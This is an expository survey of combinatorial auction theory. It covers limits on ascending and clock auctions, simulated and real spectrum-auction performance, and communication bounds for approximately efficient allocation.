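| I | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| II | 1, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 8 | 2, 6, 7 |
| III | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |

Each bidder values any pair of bundles from different divisions at 2. A single bundle is worth either 0 or slightly less than 1 to a bidder, and the auctioneer doesn't know which. At most one bidder can get a value of 2, because any two such pairs share an item. To do much better, the auctioneer must choose one division and give each bidder a bundle from it that they value, which can yield a total value of almost n.

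By the same reasoning, a bidder asks for a single bundle only when every bundle from the other divisions costs more than 1. After that, the auctioneer can learn about that bidder's values in only one division. There are as many divisions as bidders, so in at least one division the auctioneer has learned about no more than one bidder. That division may be the one with the good allocation, and the auctioneer doesn't know who should get which bundle. The auctioneer can guarantee a surplus of only 2, by giving everything to one bidder.

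After an adjustment for numbers that aren't prime, this means that no auction with rising item prices can guarantee a share above

max(4/n, 4/√m),

even with personalised prices. The bound says nothing when there are 16 items or fewer, but with 10,000 items and at least 100 bidders it is 4 per cent. The same bound holds for rising anonymous prices, even with a separate price for every bundle. In that proof, each bidder has a division of their own, whose bundles they value at 2. To learn anything about the bundles worth less than 1, the auctioneer must first make all of some bidder's favourites too expensive for anyone else to reveal an interest in them.

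Another of the theorems starts from more ordinary valuations than these proofs do. It applies to any group of bidders with substitutes valuations, for whom rising item prices normally work. Unless the group as a whole values the items additively, adding a single suitable bidder leaves an auction with rising item prices unable to find the efficient allocation. If the group consists only of bidder 2 from the two-item example, the construction adds a bidder who values the pair at 2 and each single item at 0, 1/3 or 2/3. This added bidder is a special case of bidder 1.

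### The limit is the path, not the number of bits

These theorems hold even with unlimited communication and computing power, so they don't follow from Nisan and Segal's lower bound. In the two-item example, bidder 1 would only need to send one bit saying which item is worth more. The auctioneer can't obtain that bit because the rules allow only questions about demand at rising prices.

One rising path of item prices fails in a problem that requires a single bit of communication, but it is enough in another that requires exponential communication. The second problem uses the valuations behind the lower bound in bits, where each half-sized bundle may be worth either 0 or 1. The auctioneer can test every half-sized bundle by making its items very slightly cheaper than the rest. The bidder asks for exactly that bundle if it is worth 1. Raising all prices by a tiny amount before the next test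 keeps the path rising. With 20 items, there are 184,756 tests, and increments of less than a millionth are small enough to fit them all on one path.

With many bidders, an auction with rising item prices can't guarantee a share of a higher order than 1/√m, however much communication it uses. If prices can rise and fall freely, polynomial communication is enough to guarantee a share of that order.

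### What the theorems mean for real clocks

In an earlier draft, Blumrosen and Nisan wrote that their results cast doubt on how well simpler auctions can perform, including Porter and colleagues' clock auction. Porter and colleagues had reported nearly perfect efficiency in laboratory tests. Kagel and colleagues argue that neither worst-case theorems nor experiments are enough on their own to judge these auctions. Item prices may work well for many valuations outside the classical theory even if they fail in the worst case, and experiments can cover only a few valuations. One test of an FCC design had 18 licences, which form 262,143 bundles, so no series of trials could cover every possible combination of values.

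The theorems also assume that bidders name only their best bundles, whereas the single-stage clock lets them bid on others. In the two-item example, let α be 0.90 and β be 0.40, and suppose the two prices rise together. If bidder 1 names only its best bundle, it bids only for the pair, and the surplus is 2. If bidder 1 also bids for each single item until the item's price exceeds its value to bidder 1, it will have offered about 0.90 for A. Once bidder 2 offers more than 1.10 for B, these two bids together exceed bidder 1's offer of 2 for the pair, and the auction reaches the efficient surplus of 2.90.

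Munro and Rassenti note that, with small enough price increments, efficiency would be guaranteed if bidders bid in every round on every bundle that costs less than it is worth to them. With many items, they would have to value and bid on a great many bundles, which the clock was meant to help them avoid.

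## How clock auctions performed in theory, simulation and practice, 2009 to 2026

The single-stage clock auction can lose surplus when a bidder never bids on a bundle that turns out to matter. Kagel and colleagues worked out which bids are enough, as Ziegler (2012), in *Efficiency and Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions and the Impact of Side Constraints*, recounts. Let bᵢ(S) be bidder i's highest bid for bundle S at any point in the auction, or zero if there was none. The auctioneer accepts the compatible bids with the highest total, which gives bidder i the bundle Sᵢ. If Sᵢ* is bidder i's bundle in an efficient allocation, the outcome is efficient whenever every bidder satisfies

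vᵢ(Sᵢ*) − bᵢ(Sᵢ*) ≤ vᵢ(Sᵢ) − bᵢ(Sᵢ).

The proof is the same as for the First Welfare Theorem, with bids in place of prices. A bidder therefore needs to bid high enough on only one particular bundle, but nobody knows in advance which one.

### Bids that straightforward bidders never make

Ziegler constructed markets in which bidders who always name their best bundle never make the bids that matter. One version has three items:

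| Bidder | Values |
|---|---|
| 1 | A at 10 |
| 2 | A and B together at 10, B alone at 4 |
| 3 | A and B together at 10 |
| 4 | A and C together at 10, C alone at 4 |
| 5 | A and C together at 10 |

The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1, B to bidder 2 and C to bidder 4, for a surplus of 18. In the clock auction, all three prices rise together. At a price of p per item, bidder 2 gains 10 − 2p from the pair and 4 − p from B alone, so it prefers the pair until p reaches 6, by which point neither is worth buying. Bidder 2 therefore leaves without ever bidding on B alone, bidder 4 leaves without ever bidding on C alone, and the auction ends with a surplus of 10.

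Bidders 3 and 5 win nothing, but the failure would not happen without them. Without bidder 3, nobody would compete with bidder 2 for B, so B's price would stay at zero and bidder 2 would switch to B alone once A cost more than 6.

With more items of the same kind, and single items worth almost 5, the share of the best surplus that the auction achieves falls towards 2/(m + 1), where m is the number of items. This share is a half with three items and a fifth with nine. Ziegler regards the extreme cases as degenerate, but found the pattern with two or three items in ordinary simulated markets, where the auction can still lose a third or a half of the surplus.

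### Bidding on everything

An auction under Porter and colleagues' rules can lose almost half of the surplus even if bidders bid on every profitable bundle in every round, a case Munro and Rassenti considered. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 8 and has no use for B, C or D, and three other bidders value B, C and D respectively at 1.90. Bidder 1 bids on A and on every larger bundle containing A, since those are also worth 8 to it. All four prices therefore rise to 2, where the other three bidders drop out. Bidder 1 now offers 8 for all four items but only 2 for A alone. The auctioneer sells everything to bidder 1, for a surplus of 8 instead of 13.70.

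A small rule change fixes this. The auctioneer keeps raising prices as long as any bid at the current prices is not a winning bid. In the example, bidder 1's bid on A alone then rises to 8, and together with the three bids of 1.90 it beats the offer for all four items. Ziegler proves that with this rule and small increments, bidding on everything always leads to an efficient allocation.

Bidders also need a reason to bid this way. In a version called CC+, the price of an item rises as long as any bidder asks for it, and winners make VCG payments based on all the bids. In *Efficiency with Linear Prices?* (2013), Ziegler, Martin Bichler and Pasha Shabalin showed that each bidder then does best by bidding on everything if the others do.

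Blumrosen and Nisan's theorems don't apply to CC+ because its bidders name more than their best bundles, but CC+ still doesn't save communication. Its item prices are short, but the bidders' answers are exponentially long because each bidder has bid up to full value on every bundle by the end. This makes CC+, in Ziegler's words, "almost equivalent to a VCG auction".

### Simulated bidders who leave bundles out

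Ziegler simulated 11,750 auctions to see what happens when bidders make fewer bids, with 50 random repetitions of each set-up. In one market, 15 bidders wanted paths through a network of 25 transport routes, and each valued about 16 bundles. In another, five bidders competed for nine building lots, and each valued 129 bundles. The largest market had 15 lots, with five small bidders who valued 443 bundles each on average and one big bidder who valued all 32,767 possible bundles.

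The table gives the average percentage of the best surplus, with the lowest result in brackets.

| Market | Bids in each round | Single-stage clock | CC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 routes | Best bundle only | 99.5 (94.8) | 99.6 (94.8) |
| | Ten best | 97.0 (83.2) | 99.9 (96.7) |
| | All profitable bundles | 96.8 (83.2) | 99.9 (98.6) |
| 9 lots | Best bundle only | 96.5 (71.9) | 96.5 (71.9) |
| | Ten best | 98.0 (75.2) | 98.2 (75.2) |
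| | All profitable bundles | 99.0 (90.0) | 100.0 (99.9) |
| 15 lots | Best bundle only | 83.0 (60.8) | 83.1 (60.8) |
| | Ten best | 92.1 (74.3) | 91.9 (74.3) |
| | All profitable bundles | 99.3 (89.6) | 99.9 (99.1) |

These simulated bidders never misstate a value, so none of the losses come from strategic behaviour. With 15 lots and ten bids a round, the losses come from bids that were not submitted, and better rules don't help. The rules matter more when bidders have few useful bundles. On the transport routes, under the original rules, bidding on everything did worse than bidding on one bundle, and CC+ removed most of that loss.

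Full efficiency required many bids. With 15 lots, bidders who bid on everything made about 369,000 bids per auction, compared with 1,800 for those who chose their ten best bundles and 250 for those who named only one. With nine lots, iBundle needed 485,000 bids over 1,537 rounds to reach full efficiency, while CC+ needed 80,000 bids over 295 rounds.

Ziegler also simulated the clock with a second stage, in which bidders entered values for every bundle worth more to them than its final clock price. With nine lots and bidders who had named one bundle per round, this raised the average only from 96.5 to 97.9 per cent. When the simulation also limited the number of second-stage bids, the two-stage auction did no better than CC+.

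### How many bundles people bid on

Human bidders behave more like the restricted bidders. Ziegler reports that participants in experiments by Tobias Scheffel and colleagues made 10 to 12 bids per round in auctions with item prices, regardless of how many bundles they valued. In Kagel and colleagues' experiments, bidders interested in all the items bid on 21 to 28 per cent of their profitable bundles when there were four items and 12 to 14 per cent when there were six.

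Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf compared the two-stage clock auction with the simultaneous ascending auction. In their experiment with licences in several frequency bands, the two-stage auction was less efficient and raised less revenue. They attributed this to the small number of bundles that participants bid on. The simultaneous ascending auction doesn't depend on bundle bids, because a bid for several licences also counts as a bid for each one. In the two-stage auction, the auctioneer treats a bundle without a bid as worth nothing, even if every bid submitted is truthful.

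### A guarantee when bundles are small

Bousquet, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *On the Economic Efficiency of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, proved the first general guarantee for the single-stage clock. Suppose that bidders truthfully name one best bundle per round and never ask for more than C items at once. With n bidders and m items, the auction then secures a share of the best surplus of at least the order of

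1/(C² log n log² m).

Valuations can include any complements within that limit on size.

The proof selects bids from the whole auction, starting with the highest and repeatedly adding the highest remaining bid that is compatible with those already chosen. If the selected bids have a high total, the surplus is also high, because the auctioneer's best combination brings in at least that total and the surplus can't be lower than the revenue. If the total is low, only a few bidders ever made high bids. Prices must then have risen slowly, so many of the bidders who account for much of the maximum possible surplus still had a high utility when the auction ended. The stopping rule ensures that each of them wins a bundle worth at least that utility.

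The guarantee requires each item's price to rise in proportion to the number of bidders who want it, but regulators mostly treat the size of price increments as a way to control how long an auction takes. Suppose there are eleven items, each worth 10 to anyone who wants it. Twenty bidders all want A, and two of them want each of the other ten items. With equal increments, all eleven prices rise together, and every bidder keeps asking for A and one other item until both cost 10. Since every bid includes A, the auctioneer can accept only one, for a surplus of 20 out of a possible 110. With proportional increments, A's price rises ten times as fast as the others. Bidders soon give up on A and bid on their other item alone, and the auctioneer can sell everything.

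These valuations are additive, so an item-price equilibrium exists with every price at 10. The auction fails only because it treats each bid as all or nothing.

The stopping rule is also crucial. In later two-stage auctions, the clock stage stops as soon as no two bidders want the same item, even if the best combination of bids leaves out someone who is still bidding. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 100, and two others each value A and B together at 9. With increments of 1, the others drop out when each item costs 5, because the pair then costs 10. If the auction stops there, an earlier offer of 8 for the pair beats bidder 1's offer of 5 for A, and the surplus is 9 instead of 100. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, A's price would keep rising until bidder 1 won. In slides for a talk with the same title, Bousquet, Cai and colleagues (2016) describe the sealed round of current auctions as an attempt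 to repair this problem. The sealed round can do so because it lets bidder 1 raise the bid for A, but this again depends on bidders making the right bids.

The guarantee is compatible with Blumrosen and Nisan's upper limit of max(4/n, 4/√m). In the grid behind that result, bidders want up to about 2√m items at once, so C² is about 4m and the guarantee is far below their limit. Bousquet and colleagues also show that any such guarantee must depend on bundle size, because the clock's share can fall to the order of log log m/(C log m).

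The guarantee is too weak to be useful for auctions of realistic size. With 1,024 bidders who each want one of 1,024 items, the constants in the proof guarantee only 1/480,000 of the best surplus. Giving everything to the bidder who values it most would guarantee 1/1,024. Bousquet and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constants, and the theorem mainly shows how losses grow and which rules affect them. The simultaneous ascending auction has a much stronger guarantee when there are no complements. According to their slides, Hu Fu, Robert Kleinberg and Ron Lavi proved in 2012 that it secures half of the best surplus if valuations are submodular and bidders are truthful.

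### Sealed bids that change only what rivals pay

Truthfulness is a strong assumption for the two-stage auction, even though its payments resemble VCG payments. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, studied two bidders dividing one unit of spectrum in any proportions. Suppose the clock stage stops at price p* with the whole unit taken, and bidder i's share is xᵢ*. The activity rule lets bidder i's sealed bid for another share x exceed the bid for xᵢ* by at most p*(x − xᵢ*). Because the shares can't exceed the supply, these differences add up to at most zero across the two bidders, so no permitted sealed bids can give another allocation a higher total than the clock allocation.

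With VCG payments, a bidder's sealed bids then affect only what their rival pays, not what the bidder wins or pays. A bidder who cares only about their own profit has no reason to prefer one set of sealed bids over another, but the choice changes how the rival should bid in the clock phase.

Suppose each bidder's marginal value is 2 − x when it holds a share x. An equal split is efficient and gives a surplus of 1.75. The table shows bidder 1's best response to three kinds of behaviour.

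| Bidder 2's behaviour | Bidder 1's demand on the clock | Bidder 1's share | Bidder 1 pays | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful on the clock, then raises sealed bids to match | Truthful | 1/2 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| Truthful on the clock, then leaves bids unchanged | Overstated | 2/3 | 0.44 | 1.72 |
| Asks for everything until just before the clock stops, then bids the maximum | Understated | 1/3 | 0.44 | 1.72 |

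If bidder 2 doesn't raise any bids, the auctioneer has only bidder 2's clock bids, which understate how much bidder 2 values a larger share. Extra spectrum then costs bidder 1 less than the clock price, so bidder 1 asks for too much of it.

Levin and Skrzypacz call the last kind of behaviour in the table predatory. Bidder 2 asks for the whole unit until the price is high, which gives them the right to make a high sealed bid for it. Bidder 1 must then pay the full clock price for every part of their share, instead of a lower VCG payment, and responds by asking for less.

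The loss is only 1.6 per cent of the surplus in either case, but it arises with a single good and two bidders who know their own values exactly, so it comes entirely from incentives. In 2013 Ausubel and Oleg Baranov proposed a stricter activity rule that would force sealed bids to match earlier demand. Levin and Skrzypacz think this rule would solve the problem of bids left unchanged, but not predation.

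### When bidders want rivals to pay more

A telecommunications company may want its rivals to pay more, because an expensive licence can weaken a competitor's finances and because its own bidding team may look better if others paid more. *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction* (Janssen and Kasberger, 2019) assumes that bidders care first about their own profit and prefer a rival to pay more only when their own profit would be the same. Even this slight preference creates a conflict between efficiency and the information that the clock stage should provide.

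If the clock revealed exactly how strong a bidder was, a rival could work out which large sealed bids were certain to lose and use them to raise the strong bidder's payment. Strong bidders therefore gain by imitating weaker ones. Janssen and Kasberger prove that no equilibrium is both efficient and fully revealing. In some efficient equilibria, both bidders ask for the whole supply and then drop their demand at the same moment, so the clock stops without either learning anything useful. If bidders are uncertain enough about each other, every equilibrium is inefficient.

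A sealed-bid VCG auction always has an efficient equilibrium in the same model, so the efficiency loss comes from the clock. But the model leaves out the main reason to use a clock, which is that bidders may need help deciding which bundles to value.

### What bidders did in spectrum auctions

Levin and Skrzypacz write that Australia, Austria, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had used the two-stage format by 2014. Bousquet and colleagues put the revenue from more than ten major auctions over about two years at roughly $20 billion.

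The number of bundles that bidders bid on varied widely. In the British L-band auction of 2008, eight bidders could bid on any combination of 17 licences, or 131,071 bundles. Six of the bidders made sealed bids on two bundles or fewer. Peter Cramton, who reviewed the auction for the regulator, found it hard to understand why one bidder, WorldSpace, had entered only two new bids when it seemed to value nearly any set of three small licences equally.

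In the much larger British auction of 2013, which raised over £2 billion, Vodafone and Telefónica competed for similar amounts of spectrum in the clock rounds. Vodafone then made sealed bids on 94 bundles, at prices that closely matched its earlier demand. Telefónica made six sealed bids and offered very little for anything beyond what it won. In Canada in 2014, Bell and Telus each bid on close to 500 bundles, offering almost as much as the activity rules allowed. Rogers made a single sealed bid and paid much more for its licences than the other two.

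Austria's 2013 auction looked more like predation. Three companies made over 4,000 sealed bids, more than 65 per cent of them for the largest combinations allowed, which had little chance of winning. The companies paid €2.01 billion, close to the €2.07 billion that the licences would have cost at the final clock prices. Without sealed bids they would have paid €765 million. The Austrian regulator blamed aggressive bidding for the high prices. Janssen and Kasberger note that the British regulator, Ofcom, also raised the problem of "risk-free bids" in 2014.

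The bids alone don't show how much surplus these auctions lost, because nobody outside the companies knows their true values. A bidder might submit a short list of sealed bids because it couldn't value more bundles, or because it saw no benefit in naming them. The first problem calls for easier questions, and the second for different payments or activity rules. The Austrian case suggests that long lists aren't proof of truthful bidding.

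### Whether high averages are enough

The worst cases for clock auctions require carefully arranged valuations, and simulated clocks usually did well. In Ziegler's two smaller markets, the single-stage clock averaged at least 96.5 per cent under every kind of bidding in the table. *Adaptive Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions* reports that item prices typically clear the market in some of the settings it studies, and proposes adding discounts and surcharges for bundles only when needed.

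These averages depend on how realistic the simulated valuations are, however. In the market with nine lots, Ziegler limited bidders to bundles of three because otherwise one bidder would usually have won everything. Results for small markets also didn't hold in the market with 15 lots, where auctions lost 17 per cent of the surplus on average when bidders named only their best bundle. And a regulator who sells a band of spectrum once in a decade or two can't average its losses over 50 auctions. With 15 lots and ten bids per round, the average loss was about 8 per cent, but the worst single auction lost more than a quarter of the surplus.

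## How much surplus less communication can guarantee, 2006 to 2026

A regulator might accept some loss of surplus if bidders had far less to communicate. The simplest auction with a guarantee sells all the items as one lot to the bidder who values them most, so each bidder reports only one number, their value for the whole set. The maximum surplus is the sum of the n bidders' values for the items they would receive, and none of those values can exceed the winner's value for the whole set. The sale therefore secures at least 1/n of the maximum, or half with two bidders. Nisan and Segal proved that when there are few bidders and any valuations are possible, a better guarantee requires exponential communication.

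### Beating a single lot

The proof for two bidders uses the same valuations as the bound in bits. Every bundle is worth 0 or 1, and all values are known in advance except those of the K bundles with exactly half of the m items. The surplus of any allocation is therefore 0, 1 or 2. A procedure that guarantees more than half of the best surplus must find an allocation worth more than 1 when the best is 2, and more than 1/2 when the best is 1. Because surplus is a whole number, that allocation must be worth 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The procedure therefore always finds an efficient allocation, which takes at least K bits.

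With 40 items, that is about 16 gigabytes, or the 164 years of typing calculated earlier for exact efficiency. By this bound, guaranteeing 51 per cent of the surplus takes as much communication as guaranteeing all of it.

With more bidders, Nisan and Segal use a different construction:

1. Divide the items into n parts in D different ways, so that any two parts from different divisions have an item in common.
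2. Give each bidder a private list of divisions. A bundle is worth 1 to bidder i if it contains the i-th part of a division on the list, and 0 otherwise.
3. If one division is on every list, each bidder can receive their part of it, for a surplus of n. If no two lists overlap, any two acceptable bundles share an item, so only one bidder can be satisfied and the surplus is 1.
4. A procedure that guarantees more than 1/n has to tell these two cases apart. Jaikumar Radhakrishnan and Venkatesh Srinivasan proved that this takes at least D ln 2 / n bits.

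Random divisions supply exponentially many such divisions, whereas the square grid in the proof about clock auctions supplied only n. If each item goes into one of the n parts at random, two given parts from different divisions share no items with probability below e^(−m/n²). A collection of D divisions has at most n²D² pairs of parts to check, so a suitable collection exists with D about e^(m/2n²)/n. The minimum communication is therefore about ln 2 · e^(m/2n²)/n² bits.

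| Bidders | Items | Minimum bits for a share above 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 5,153 |
| 3 | 400 | 345 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3.4 million |

The bound is strong only when n is well below √m. For ten bidders and 1,000 items, it rules out almost nothing. But it implies that in large auctions, where n can be just below √m, polynomial communication can't guarantee a share of the surplus of a noticeably higher order than 1/√m.

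### Hard cases on average

Nisan and Segal extended the worst-case bound to averages by showing that, for some probability distributions over valuations, even an expected share of the surplus slightly above 1/n requires exponential communication on average. These distributions come from the same construction with lists of divisions, and the bidders' valuations in them depend on one another.

The result is weaker for two bidders with independent valuations. Each bidder likes a random collection of the K even splits, drawn from a distribution that László Babai, Peter Frankl and János Simon had used to study whether two sets overlap. Achieving at least 99.5 per cent of the expected surplus then requires on the order of √K bits. For 40 items, √K is about 371,000.

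These lists can't be very long or very short, because bidders who like half the splits will soon find one in common by trying splits at random, and bidders who like only a few can name them all. Nisan and Segal don't claim that their distributions are realistic, so the results show only that averaging doesn't always remove the problem.

### A greedy auction that secures about 1/√m

When there are many bidders, an auctioneer can do better than a single lot with very little communication. Nisan and Segal adapt a method by Daniel Lehmann and colleagues. In each round, every remaining bidder names the bundle S of unsold items with the highest ratio

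v(S)/√|S|,

where |S| is the number of items in S, and states that ratio. The bidder with the highest ratio gets the bundle and leaves. With ten bidders, this takes at most 55 announcements.

Dividing each bid by the square root of the number of items it covers avoids two opposite mistakes. The first is choosing the bid with the highest total value. If one bidder values all 100 items together at 1.01 and 100 others each value a different single item at 1, this yields a surplus of 1.01 when 100 was possible. The second is choosing the bid with the highest value per item. If one bidder values item A at 1.01 and another values all 100 items together at 100, the auctioneer sells A to the first bidder and can no longer sell all 100 items to the second.

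The method guarantees at least 1/√(2m) of the best allocation's total value. Let Tᵢ be the bundle bidder i receives in the best allocation, and match Tᵢ to the first sale that takes one of its items or removes bidder i. Bidder i could still have named Tᵢ at that point, so the ratio for Tᵢ was no higher than the winner's. A sale of bundle S is matched to at most |S| + 1 of these bundles, which together contain at most m items. Their total value is then at most √(2m) times the value of S to its buyer, and adding up over all sales gives the guarantee.

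Nisan and Segal give the share as 1/√m, which is correct if each bidder wants only one particular bundle, but the share can be slightly lower otherwise. Suppose bidder 1 wants one of two items and values A at 1.01 and B at 1, while bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 1. Bidder 1 takes A and leaves, for a surplus of 1.01, whereas giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2 would produce 2.

Blumrosen and Nisan could not find a way to run this method with item prices, because the question put to each bidder involves the square root of a bundle's size. They instead ask each bidder for the bundle with the highest value per item. The auctioneer can find it by charging the same price for every item and searching for the highest price at which the bidder still buys something. After selling bundles, the auctioneer checks whether giving everything to one bidder would be better. This check prevents a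 sale of A alone from spoiling a sale worth 100.

The guarantee is a share of 1/n or 1/(4√m), whichever is higher. The proof separates the bundles in the best allocation by size:

- **More than √m items.** There are fewer than √m such bundles, and none is worth more than the final surplus, because the auctioneer considered giving its bidder everything. If these bundles provide at least half of the best surplus, the share is at least 1/(2√m).
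- **At most √m items.** Blame each bundle on the first sale that overlaps it, or on its bidder's own purchase if no sale does. The values per item of all these bundles then add up to at most twice the final surplus. Each bundle has at most √m items, so their total value is at most 2√m times the final surplus. If they provide more than half of the best surplus, the share is at least 1/(4√m).

For 100 items the formula guarantees a fortieth, so it improves on the single lot only when there are more than 40 bidders. Extra copies of the items help more. According to Blumrosen and Nisan, with k copies of each of m items, the best possible share is of the order of 1/m^(1/(k+1)). For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, a second copy raises this share from about 1/32 to 1/10.

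### Why value queries do worse

An auctioneer who can ask only what bundles are worth can't match this. In Blumrosen and Nisan's proof, k bidders each value any bundle with more than half of the items at 1. Each may also value a hidden bundle of m/k of the m items at 1. The maximum surplus is k if every bidder has a hidden bundle and none of them overlap, but only 1 if every bidder needs more than half of the items.

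A value query about at most half of the items is informative only if it covers the bidder's whole hidden bundle. If the bundle is random, the probability that a query covers it is at most 2^(−m/k). With 400 items and ten bidders, the auctioneer may need 2^40 value queries, about a trillion, to guarantee more than a tenth of the surplus. One demand query to each bidder is enough. If every item costs 1/80, a hidden bundle of 40 items costs 0.50 and any bundle of more than 200 items costs more than 2.50, so the bidder asks for the hidden one.

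The result limits value queries to a share on the order of log m/m, and a later construction for truthful auctions reaches that order.

### What restrictions on valuations allow

Limited communication can guarantee much more of the surplus when bidders don't have strong complementarities. The table shows how much polynomial communication can guarantee with any number of truthful bidders. A valuation is subadditive if a bundle is never worth more than the combined value of its parts.

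| Valuations | Best known share | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| XOS | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| Unrestricted | order of 1/√m | nearly the same order |

The substitutes result comes from the ellipsoid method with demand queries. The figure of 63.2 per cent, or 1 − 1/e, comes from Uriel Feige's method for rounding the fractional solution of the same linear program. Each bidder draws one bundle at random, with the fractions as probabilities. Several bidders may draw the same item, so a lottery decides who gets it. If many bidders each have a small chance of drawing an item, and those chances add up to 1, the probability that nobody draws it is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The lotteries can be arranged so that a bidder who draws an item gets it at least 63.2 per cent of the time.

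Under an XOS valuation, the value of the drawn bundle is a sum of amounts for its items, so a bidder who loses each item at most 36.8 per cent of the time loses at most 36.8 per cent of the bundle's value on average. With complements, losing one item could eliminate the bundle's entire value. For two XOS bidders, the same method guarantees three quarters of the maximum surplus.

Feige also found a way to guarantee half of the surplus for subadditive valuations. Until 2018, the known upper limit for n bidders was 1/2 + 1/(2n), or three quarters with two bidders. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues closed this gap for two bidders in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018), proving that guaranteeing more than half requires exponential communication. Selling everything to one of the two bidders as a single lot already guarantees half, so knowing that they are subadditive doesn't improve the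 guarantee without exponential communication.

### The unsettled case of diminishing returns

Nisan and Segal's proof that exact efficiency takes exponential communication for submodular valuations can't use ties between a valuation and its dual, because the dual has increasing returns. They create ties only among even splits instead. A slightly simplified version of their proof uses these valuations, for an even number of items m:

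- A bundle with fewer than half of the items is worth 2/m per item.
- A bundle with more than half is worth 1.
- Each bundle with exactly half is worth either 1 or 1 − 1/m.

Each extra item adds 2/m to a bundle's value while the bundle stays below half the items. The item that brings it to half adds 1/m or 2/m, the next adds at most 1/m, and later items add nothing, so returns diminish whatever the half-sized bundles are worth.

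Pair bidder 1's valuation v with a partner v̂ for bidder 2. The partner has the same form, and values each half-sized bundle S at

v̂(S) = 2 − 1/m − v(all except S).

Every even split then has a surplus of 2 − 1/m, while an uneven split has at most 2 − 2/m. With four items, for example, a pair is worth 0.75 or 1, every even split yields 1.75, and every other allocation yields at most 1.50.

Suppose the pairs (v, v̂) and (w, ŵ) lead to the same message, which must name an even split. Let S be bidder 1's half. The bidders also accept this message for the pair (v, ŵ), so the difference v(S) − w(S) must be at least as high as for any other half-sized bundle. They accept it for (w, v̂) too, so the difference must also be at least as low as for any other. It is therefore the same for every half-sized bundle. If the value of one half-sized bundle is fixed at 1 in advance, the difference must be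 zero, so v and w are identical. The other K − 1 half-sized bundles can each have either value, so 2^(K−1) valuations all need different messages, which requires at least K − 1 bits.

Any mistake in these cases loses at least 1/m out of a surplus of at most 2, so guaranteeing any share of the surplus above 1 − 1/(2m) requires the same number of bits. With 40 items, guaranteeing more than 98.75 per cent of the surplus takes about 138 billion bits.

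Half of the maximum surplus is easy to guarantee. The auctioneer goes through the items in any order and gives each one to the bidder for whom it adds the most value to what they already hold. With 40 items and ten bidders, this takes 400 numbers. Suppose an item adds g to its winner's value. Taking it from the bidder who would get it in the best allocation lowers that allocation's value by at most g. Later items may also add less to the winner's value, but by at most g in total. Each gain of g therefore reduces the surplus still achievable by at most 2g, so the gains add up to at least half of the maximum.

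Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012), in *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, proved the first upper limit that stays below 1 as the number of items grows. They construct submodular valuations with exponentially many "peaks", bundles worth more than others of the same size. With two bidders, a peak is worth 1 and an ordinary half-sized bundle about 8/9. If some split gives both bidders a peak, the maximum surplus is 2. Otherwise it is about 1 + 8/9, which is 17/18 of 2. Distinguishing the two cases takes exponential communication. With more bidders the limit falls to 1 − 1/(2e), or 81.6 per cent.

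For submodular valuations, the largest share of the surplus that less communication can guarantee lies between 63.2 and 81.6 per cent. Value queries alone can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 per cent, but no more. Feige and Jan Vondrák showed in 2010 that demand queries can do better, though only by about four millionths of the surplus, according to Qiu and colleagues. The gap seems to have stayed open since. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 6 October 2026) still relies on the results of 2010 and 2012 for these valuations.

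### Identical items: a small sacrifice saves a lot

When all m items are identical, exact efficiency can require communicating m numbers, one for each quantity, but Nisan and Segal showed that approximate efficiency requires far less communication.

The auctioneer asks bidders to round their values down to multiples of some small amount. Each bidder can then describe their rounded valuation by naming the quantities at which it steps up. Suppose two bidders want a million identical units and the auctioneer will accept a loss of 1 per cent of the surplus. The bidders can round to multiples of 0.5 per cent of the higher of their two values for the full million, because each bidder's rounding then loses at most 0.5 per cent of the surplus. Each rounded valuation has at most 200 steps, and naming a quantity takes 20 bits, so the bidders send about 8,000 bits instead of a million numbers.

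Doubling the number of units adds one bit per step, or 400 bits in all. For any fixed accuracy and number of bidders, communication grows only with log m. Increasing precision takes more communication, since halving the permitted loss doubles the number of steps. Nisan and Segal proved that some such growth is unavoidable, because guaranteeing a loss below 1/(4m) of the surplus takes at least m − 1 bits.

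The contrast is even sharper for a divisible good, such as electricity. Xavier Calsamiglia had shown that exact efficiency can then require communicating infinitely many numbers. But if small changes in quantity never cause large jumps in value, the seller can divide the good into small equal units and use the staircase method. For such goods, the amount of communication needed for exact efficiency greatly overstates the practical difficulty.

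### Simple bidders who make the problem harder

The limits for XOS and subadditive valuations assume that every bidder belongs to the class. In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues asked what happens when some bidders outside it have valuations short enough to communicate in full, such as a bidder who wants one particular bundle and nothing else. Adding such bidders lowers the share that polynomial communication can secure from 63.2 per cent to one half for XOS valuations, and from one half to one third for subadditive ones, even though with only such bidders the auctioneer could collect every valuation and find the best allocation.

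One of their illustrations has 24 items in a grid of four rows and six columns. Each of four XOS bidders wants items from their own row, and each of six simple bidders wants one whole column. An XOS bidder gets full value from two items in their row if the items' columns form a pair on that bidder's private list. Columns 5 and 6 are the only pair on all four lists. Suppose each group's values can add up to at most 1. Giving columns 5 and 6 to the XOS bidders and the other four columns to four of the simple bidders then yields 1 + 4/6, or about 1.67.

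In larger grids, the XOS bidders need only a tiny fraction of the columns, so the best surplus is close to 2. But their lists are exponentially long, and the auctioneer can't find the common entry with polynomial communication. Giving the XOS bidders many columns would satisfy them but leave the simple bidders with almost nothing. Either way, the auctioneer gets a surplus of only about 1. The XOS bidders never compete with each other for an item, but the problem is still hard because the simple bidders' surplus depends on all the XOS bidders using the same columns.

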